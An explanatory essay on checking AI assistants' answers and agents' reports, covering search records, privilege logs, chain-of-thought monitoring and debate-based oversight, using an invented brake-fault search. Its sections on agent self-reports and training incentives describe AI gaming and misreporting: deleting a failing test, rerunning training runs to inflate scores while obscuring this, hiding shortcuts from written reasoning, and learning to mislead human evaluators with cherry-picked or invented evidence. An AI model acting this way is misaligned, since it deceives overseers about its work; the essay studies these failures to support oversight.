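To follow paragraph .10A, an assistant would record which mailbox or website each item came from, when it fetched the item and what it did to the text, and someone would then test the result. The delivery company holds the original messages, so a simple program could compare all 212 retrieved messages with them. The company could also test its controls by sending a few awkward messages through the same process, such as a forwarded chain, a photo of the defect book and a date in each format, and checking the output.

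Each saved copy of a web page should come with a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the copy, a new hash of it will no longer match the recorded one. The hash can't show that the copy was complete when it was saved.

Testing everything this way takes time, and auditors complained about it. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote that paragraph .10A had raised practical questions and that talks with the PCAOB's staff had not been enough. It asked for guidance or targeted amendments (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB responded in September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The board won't treat the lack of a separate test as a violation if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. Its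 staff published worked examples on 1 October (PCAOB, 2025).

An organisation could adopt the same compromise for its assistant. An email that the assistant copied whole from the company's archive needs little checking, but if the assistant extracted text from a photo of handwriting, somebody should check the text against the photo.

### A record for the brake-fault search

These rules suggest the contents of a record that an assistant could keep for each search. The one below is invented.

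| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did any staff know of a brake fault before 1 March? | Officer |
| Time and system | 12 May, 14:05 to 14:09, with the model's version and settings | Software |
| Places searched | Company email and dispatch messages (40,000 in all). No access to the workshop's group chat | Software |
| Queries | "brake fault" | Software |
| Result set | 212 messages, listed by number in ranked order | Software |
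| Items opened | Messages 1 to 60 | Software |
| Exact passage | Message 31, from a mechanic, 6 February: "bled the brake lines on van 12 again, still soft" | Software |
| Transformations | Removed nine photos and cut four threads to their latest message | Software |
| Rejected sources | Message 2: newsletter about brake-pad prices. Message 31: routine servicing | Model |
| Rival conclusion | The 6 February repair failed, so the workshop knew of a fault. Rejected because no message calls it a fault | Model |
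| Conclusion | No | Model |
| Reviewed by | Nobody yet | Officer |

An officer could read this in two minutes and see several things to do. The assistant tried only one query, so the officer should try others. It had no access to the group chat, so someone should get access. It never opened 152 of the messages it found, and the dispatcher's warning about van 12 could be one of them. Its reason for rejecting the rival conclusion is poor, because a mechanic can know that a brake is faulty without writing the word "fault".

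The last column matters because the entries differ in reliability. The search software logs each query when it runs, regardless of what the model later writes about it. The model writes its own reasons for rejecting a source, and they could be wrong or incomplete. Mixing the two in one fluent paragraph makes the reasons look as reliable as the log.

The record doesn't always have to list every message. Under paragraph .10 of AS 1215, an auditor who inspected every check over $10,000 from the October journal can write just that. An auditor who took every 40th invoice can give the first invoice number and the interval. These descriptions work because another auditor could apply them to the same records and get the same items. "The top 60 results for 'brake fault'" would work too, if the company kept a frozen copy of the archive and the same search software. On the open web, or in an archive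 that grows every day, the same query can return different items next week, so the assistant needs to list the items it retrieved.

A long research run may produce thousands of log entries, which nobody will read in full. AS 1215 addresses this problem by requiring the auditor to identify all significant findings in one completion document, which can refer to the rest of the file for details. The table above could serve that purpose, with each entry linked to the full log.

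The standard also requires an audit firm's office, before it issues a report, to obtain certain papers from the other offices that took part, including information about significant findings that contradicts the final conclusion. Similarly, when an assistant splits a search among several agents, each agent should have to pass on, word for word, the items that count against its own summary. Otherwise, if one agent reads the mechanic's note and returns only "brake servicing, nothing unusual", the model that writes the answer would not receive the contradicting evidence.

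### Listing what the officer can't see

The privilege log used in US litigation is a model for handling messages that the officer has no right to read. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds a document because it is privileged must state its claim and describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content.

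An assistant could produce a similar log:

| Item | Description | Reason withheld | Read by the assistant? | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 88 | Email, 19 February, workshop manager to the company's lawyer, about vehicle maintenance | Legal advice | No | Head of legal |
| 14 messages | January and February, drivers to the personnel department, about sick leave | Medical details | No | Head of personnel |

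The officer can't open the email, but the first log entry shows that the workshop manager consulted a lawyer about maintenance nine days before the end of February. That is a good reason to ask the head of legal to read the message before anyone signs a statement, and the officer wouldn't have known to ask without the log.

Unlike a privilege log for lawyers, this log needs the fourth column. If the assistant didn't read the 15 messages, its "no" doesn't cover them, and it should say so in the answer. If it did read them, its answer might reveal something confidential.

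The descriptions are hard to get right. The officer would learn nothing from "Email about work", while "asks whether we are liable for van 12's brakes" would disclose the request for legal advice. Long logs are also expensive. The committee that wrote the rule noted in 1993 that describing each document in detail might be unduly burdensome when there are many, especially if the party can describe them by category, which is why the 14 messages about sick leave share one row. Since December 2025 the federal rules have required the parties to discuss early in a case how they will prepare these logs, and a company would do well to settle the format before an urgent search.

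A log doesn't prove that the right documents were withheld. When parties dispute a claim of privilege, a judge can read the document in private. Similarly, the company could have someone with full access check a random sample of the withheld items, because an assistant that marks too many messages as confidential can hide evidence without anyone intending it.

### When an agent reports on its own work

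An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments usually finishes with a report on what it did. The report is a synthesized answer, and the raw evidence is the agent's tool output, code changes and any test results.

Suppose the delivery company asks an agent to repair the program that schedules brake inspections, and the agent reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." The program failed one of its 42 tests before the repair and passed all 41 afterwards. The report is true, but the list of code changes shows that the agent deleted the failing test. The best check is to run the original 42 tests on a clean copy of the new program, so that the agent's choices can't affect which tests count.

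*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a human method, published in a paper that neither model had seen. At similar training times, the part of Sol's method that followed the rules achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

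The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Suppose a useless method's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, a single run will match the baseline, but the best of ten will beat it by about 3 points. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell that gain from a real one.

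The transcripts showed both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that they drew on existing work.

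Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence against the logs might have turned up little. The researchers had to start from events in the logs and check whether the write-up disclosed them.

GPT-6 Astra, the agent in a later test, had probably seen the human method, SDPO, in its training data. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, so the researchers learned more about the idea's origin from the record of its work, which showed that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

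A log can show that code ran and a test passed, but an expert still has to decide whether the work answered the question. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The problems included poor judgment about what makes research publishable and a failure to back out of dead ends. The team released its expert reviews along with the agents' files and logs, so outsiders can check the experts' judgments.

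An automated reviewer doesn't remove the need for the files behind a paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the automated reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation". A review that also considered the files exposed three kinds of failure.

For an agent's report to be testable, the record should include every run, with the number of attempts next to the best score. It should also include every change to the code or the tests, and the commands that produced each reported number. The agent should not be able to edit any of this. An auditor may not delete anything from a completed file, and under paragraph .16 of AS 1215 any later addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The same rule would stop an agent from editing its log to match its report.

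### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and Epoch AI's researchers learned a good deal from it. When a model writes that it is rerunning an experiment in the hope of a better score, readers have a strong reason to discount that score, and the researchers could confirm the reruns in the logs. The text still doesn't establish a motive, and Owen and Bye consider it unclear how far the reruns reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

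Reasoning that mentions nothing wrong is much weaker evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible in training,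 mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at first and about 80 later. Someone monitoring the model by counting mentions would conclude that the problem had shrunk slightly, although the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from about 11 to about 46.

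The change also reduces what a clean piece of reasoning is worth. If 10% of runs contain a shortcut and honest runs never mention one, the chance that a run with no mention contains a shortcut is:

(0.1 × s) ÷ (0.1 × s + 0.9)

Here *s* is the share of shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. When *s* is 11.2%, the chance is about 1.2%, and when *s* is 36.4%, it is about 3.9%. Clean reasoning is still some reassurance in both cases, but more than three times as many shortcuts go unmentioned in the second. A monitor can't learn *s* from the reasoning alone, because measuring it requires finding the shortcuts some other way, such as by inspecting the code.

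Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to the brake-fault record. If the company rewarded its assistant for giving convincing reasons for rejecting messages, the reasons would probably become more convincing whether or not the rejections improved. The company should reward correct decisions about messages and not score the written reasons.

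Some models can also control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. An overseer should therefore treat reasoning as a source of leads and look for proof in the logs, even though a model with this ability may not use it to hide anything.

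### What a record costs

Storing text is cheap. If each search produced a megabyte of records and the company ran 1,000 searches a day, seven years of records would take up about 2.6 terabytes. At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $64 a month. Logs of agents that produce images or trained models could be thousands of times larger. For those, keeping the commands, the scores and a hash of each large file might be enough.

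Privacy is a bigger problem. A record that contains the full text of 212 messages is a second copy of them, outside the archive's access controls, and it may survive after the company has deleted the originals. The queries can be sensitive too, because a search for one mechanic's name next to "brake fault" shows whom the officer suspects. The company can reduce these risks by keeping only message numbers and hashes in the record and leaving the text in the archive. But a hash won't help anyone read a message the company has deleted, so for a signed statement, the company should preserve the messages themselves under restricted access.

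How long to keep a record should depend on how the company used the answer. Auditors must keep their files for seven years, but the record of a search used to decide which van to inspect first might be needed for only a month. The PCAOB seems willing to shorten retention where it can. In September 2026 it voted to cut the retention period for firms' quality-control documentation from seven years to five, though not for audit files. The change still needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

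A company may also worry that a record of rejected evidence could be used against it in court. The brake-fault record would show that the assistant had seen the mechanic's note and considered whether the repair had failed, which could embarrass the company if it had already signed its statement. But the note would be in the archive anyway, and the record gives the officer a chance to find it before signing.

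The most awkward problem is that the assistant may invent its reasons afterwards. It can drop a message because the message ranked low and later say it was "not relevant to brake safety". If the officer asks a month later about the mechanic's note, the assistant will base its reply on whatever is in the record. Like an auditor's oral explanation, that reply can clarify the written evidence but can't replace it.

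The assistant should therefore record each reason when it rejects the item, before it writes the answer, and quote the words the reason depends on. "Routine servicing" is hard to assess on its own, but adding "because the note says 'bled the brake lines'" lets the officer see that the assistant ignored the words "again" and "still soft". If the assistant adds a reason later, the record should show the date it was added, as AS 1215 requires of auditors.

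The company can also test whether a stated reason made any difference. Say the assistant rejects a driver's complaint because it is dated 4 March, after the cutoff. The officer can change the date to 4 February in a copy of the archive and run the search again. If the assistant still rejects the complaint, the date can't have been the whole reason. Since answers can vary between attempts, the officer should repeat the search several times with each date.

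## Guarding against evidence selected to persuade

An answer can cite a genuine source for every claim and still be slanted, as in the earlier account of the workshop's repairs. The assistant could support its "no" with three reassuring messages about brakes and leave out the mechanic's "still soft" and the dispatcher's warning about new drivers.

Three genuine messages prove very little if somebody picked them for their content. If 11 of the 212 messages are reassuring about brakes, an assistant looking for three reassuring ones will always find them, whatever is in the other 201. Three messages drawn at random would all be reassuring only about once in 9,500 draws.

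A slant like this can arise by accident. A deliberate one is a harder problem, because an adviser who wants the checker to reach a particular conclusion will leave out the evidence whose absence the checker is least likely to notice. Economists worked out in the 1980s when this tactic succeeds.

### When silence gives the adviser away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is the other standard source for this idea.

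Suppose an inspector has given van 12's brakes a score of 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely. The workshop manager has the certificate and wants the officer to believe the brakes are in good condition. The manager can show the certificate or withhold it, but can't forge one. The officer knows the inspection took place.

If the officer learned nothing from a manager's silence, the officer would guess the average score, 62.5. A manager with a 75 or a 100 would do better by showing the certificate. Silence would then mean a 25 or a 50, which average 37.5, so a manager with a 50 would show it too. Only a manager with a 25 would still keep quiet, so the officer could infer the score from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

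Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers can nevertheless withhold information. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone inspected the van, and a manager without a certificate can't prove that none exists. Silence now has an innocent explanation. If managers with a 25 or a 50 keep quiet, the officer's best estimate after silence is:

(0.5 × 62.5 + 0.125 × 25 + 0.125 × 50) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 54

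The first term covers the vans that nobody inspected, and the other two cover the hidden low scores. Since the officer assumes 54 when no score is reported, a manager gains by hiding a 50 and showing a 75. Both low scores therefore stay hidden, and the officer rates a van that scored 25 as a 54. If the officer were 90% sure that an inspection had taken place, only the 25 would stay hidden, and the estimate for a van with no reported score would fall to about 37. An adviser can hide less when the checker knows more about what evidence exists.

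An officer who gets a short answer with three quotations is in the position that Dye described. The officer doesn't know whether a worrying message exists, and an assistant that shows three of 212 messages could have left out any of the others just to keep the answer short.

Access to the result set moves the officer towards the first case, even if the officer doesn't read all of it. An officer who can see that the search returned a mechanic's 6 February message about van 12 can ask why the answer doesn't mention it. A record of rejected sources would show the assistant's reason for leaving it out.

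Unravelling also depends on the officer assuming that any missing evidence is unfavourable, and a busy officer may not notice that anything is missing. The assistant also chose the search terms, which can keep a revealing message out of the results, so the officer should choose at least one of the queries.

### How training can create a motive

An assistant gains nothing if the workshop looks good, but its training may have rewarded it for being convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If people can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, this training rewards both.

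*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

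| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in people's approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers people accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were correct barely more often. In the first column, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. Those people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, right and wrong, which is worse than guessing at random.

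The model had learned to pick out fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer, and even people who checked the passage found this hard to detect. It invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the later inventions more convincing. On the programming task, the model began writing wrong programs that passed all the students' tests, although it never saw those tests in training.

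Having the raw evidence did not protect people in this experiment, but they had little time to use it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. An officer who gets the 212 messages five minutes before a deadline would also have little time to use them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true answers as the reward. These models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the original reward was at fault. The researchers then tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

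These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the numbers don't measure how often current assistants mislead people. But developers still create the same incentive when they reward a model for winning approval from people who can't check its answers. More recent work found a similar effect with a different reward. In the Google training run described earlier, penalizing a model for taking shortcuts made it much less likely to mention the ones it took.

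### Training assistants to quote their sources

One response is to make models show evidence that raters can check. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, follow links, save passages as references, and write an answer from those passages. They first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. For each new question, the best version wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

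People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. But Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw an early sign of this in the model's usual acceptance of a question's assumptions. They added that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit.

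Menick, Trebacz and colleagues made the evidence easier to check in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Their model, DeepMind's GopherCite, followed each claim with a quotation from a page found through Google Search, and the software allowed only exact quotations. Raters judged whether each claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it both to train GopherCite and to choose among its answers.

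GopherCite's best answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, these figures rose above 90% and 80%.

On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues explain that requiring a supporting quote encourages such answers, because probably no page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote for the true answer.

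The officer's "no" has the same difficulty. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a short quotation can't support because the proof would be a list of every president's occupations. They also warn that exact quotations can be cherry-picked. A quotation from a study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other teams failed to replicate the result.

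Two features of GopherCite's method made cherry-picking likely. The model generated its claim before its quotation, so it chose the quotation to fit a conclusion it had already stated. The reward model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the document, because the researchers wanted it to have the same information as the raters. GopherCite was therefore not penalized for using a quotation that the next paragraph contradicted.

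A company that scores its own assistant's answers can correct the second problem. Raters who see only the messages the assistant selected will reward the three reassuring ones about brakes. For a sample of questions, the company can instead have raters read the result set before they see the answer, and mark the answer down if it omits a message that would change the conclusion. This takes hours per question, so the sample will be small.

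### One adviser or two

Both papers suggest adding an opponent who looks for evidence on the other side. In this setup, which researchers call debate, two advisers argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as advisers, mostly from New York University's debate team. They argued about hard questions on science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. They could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, so judges didn't have to worry about forged evidence. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy.

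By the end of a session, consultants had shown the judge 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in a debate. But the consultants chose the extracts, and those arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The researchers found that in 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. That is about 13 of 25 mistakes, so the percentage is rough, but it shows how genuine extracts can mislead someone who can't open the source.

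In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The lack of rebuttals may be one reason why DeepMind's one-turn display of opposing fact-checks helped its raters so little.

The ten-point advantage depends partly on the consultant being wrong half the time. Most assistants are wrong much less often, so it is more useful to look separately at how often judges reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. In consultancies, judges rejected 60% of wrong answers. If the consultancies split evenly between right and wrong answers, the judges must also have rejected about 12% of the right ones. A debate always has one adviser on each side, so judges there rejected 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones.

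If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, debate would lead people to catch 2.4 more errors and reject 3.6 more correct answers per hundred answers. Ignoring reading time, debate is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is true for a signed statement and for many smaller decisions. These figures depend on judges behaving the same way if they knew the assistant was usually right, but they would probably trust it more and catch fewer errors.

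Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with AI advisers and a similar set of stories.

| Advisers and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| AI advisers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
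| AI advisers, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI advisers, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The second row differs because Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, which quoted little and was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for a right one.

Khan and colleagues had each adviser write up to 16 versions of an argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. More persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate when there were two advisers, because persuasion helped the honest side more, but less accurate when there was only one. An organisation that relies on a single assistant should therefore expect its checkers to do worse as the assistant becomes more persuasive, unless the assistant also makes fewer mistakes.

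### When the judge can read the evidence

In all those experiments the judge had no access to the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine tasks, and on three of them compared debate with giving the judge the full article. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it didn't beat giving the judge the article. On tasks where the judge had all the information, such as mathematics, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. An officer who can read the messages in an afternoon should do that rather than listen to two assistants debate them.

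Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is much closer to how an ordinary assistant works. Judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted right answers slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

More recent work explains some of the mixed results on tasks where nothing is hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions.

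Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis, but it plausibly applies to people too. If a critic tells the officer that the mechanic's note shows a failed repair, the officer should open the note instead of just deciding which assistant sounds more sensible.

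Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which some judges stopped too soon. A likely reason is that the earlier judges couldn't see the story and needed more rounds to get evidence from the debaters, whereas the judges in Elasky's study could see the whole problem from the start. An officer with access to the messages could therefore ask for one critique and then check it, which takes less work than a debate.

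### Judges who already have an opinion

An officer who has worked with the mechanics for years may start out sure that they would have reported a fault. Two studies have tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but the benefit was larger for people with mainstream views. When they stayed wrong, a consultancy raised their confidence about twice as much as a debate did.

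Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

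The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply that it came from a net 15 of 92 people, and the group's final accuracy of 57.6% was only slightly better than a coin toss. The debate group also happened to start lower, which left it more room to improve, and chance could explain the gap between its final score and the other group's 48.8%. Pooling the judgments of small groups and giving more weight to confident members worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting group members discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

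Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. One small open model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that wants a cheap model to judge between two assistants should first test that model on questions with known answers.

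Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which could weaken the incentive that Wen and colleagues identified. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

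### When the evidence is too much to read or too hard to judge

The full archive would take the officer about ten weeks to read, and most readers could not follow some evidence, such as a long mathematical proof, however much time they had. In such cases, handing over everything does not protect the reader, and it may help an adviser who wants to hide something. Each of the alternatives below can still let a wrong answer through.

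**Opposing selections.** The officer could ask one assistant for the ten messages that best show staff knew of the fault, and another for the ten that best show they didn't. The first list matters far more for checking a "no" answer. Menick and colleagues suggest treating a negative claim as supported if an opponent fails to find evidence against it. The "no" looks much safer if the most damaging messages the first assistant can find are a newsletter and a complaint about a bicycle than if they include "still soft" and "don't give van 12 to the new drivers".

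This safeguard is only as good as the opposing assistant's search. If both assistants choose from the same 212 messages, and the driver's message about the pedal isn't among them, neither will find it. An assistant looking for guilt will also return innocent messages and make them sound suspicious, which could be unfair to a mechanic. Two lists of ten messages look equally strong even if one assistant had a hundred more and the other had none, so the officer should ask how many more each had. If the officer can't tell what "still soft" implies, a second list won't help, but a fleet engineer might.

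A different assistant, or a person, could repeat the search without seeing the first answer. With the figures assumed earlier, one assistant misses the only revealing message 27% of the time, and when it answers "no", it has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a second assistant misses messages independently of the first, both miss it about 7% of the time, and when both answer "no", they have a 3% chance of being wrong. But two assistants may share a search engine and training data, and tend to miss the same messages. If the second finds only a third of what the first missed, both miss the message 18% of the time, and the chance that their shared "no" is wrong is about 7%.

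Two searchers who disagree could discuss their answers before reporting back. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and let either one change its mind. On very hard exam questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with a debate. The method assumes that the advisers are honest. They also sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the judge then can't tell that anything is wrong. The officer should therefore see both original answers, including any message that one searcher persuaded the other to leave out.

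**Random checks.** In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study how a person can check an argument they couldn't have produced. The person checks small parts of the argument and accepts the claim only after enough of them pass. If the person picks the parts at random, an AI can't steer them away from the weak part. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, there is a limit on the chance of accepting one, however the AI behaves.

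That chance can be small. Suppose an assistant claims that a brake-inspection timetable meets all 500 of its requirements, but the timetable breaks one. A person who checks 50 requirements at random would find the problem only 10% of the time. Some calculations are easier to test. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests, each with a new random column, at most about 3% of the time.

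Extra checks also give the person more chances to make a mistake. If they do each check correctly 98% of the time, and every mistake looks like a failed check, a correct timetable would pass all 50 checks only 36% of the time. The officer should repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim.

In mathematics and some software, a model can write its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Nobody has to follow the argument, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the check. But this works only for claims that can be stated formally. A proof assistant can't determine, for example, whether a mechanic who wrote "still soft" knew of a fault.

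Zhang and colleagues note that the formal statement may also differ from what people think it means. For example, an agent could prove that its new scheduling program never lets an active van go more than 30 days without a brake inspection. If the program marks overdue vans as inactive, the proof is still valid, but van 12 could go a year without an inspection. The statement and its definitions may fit on one page even if the proof runs to thousands, so someone who knows what the depot means by "active" should read that page.
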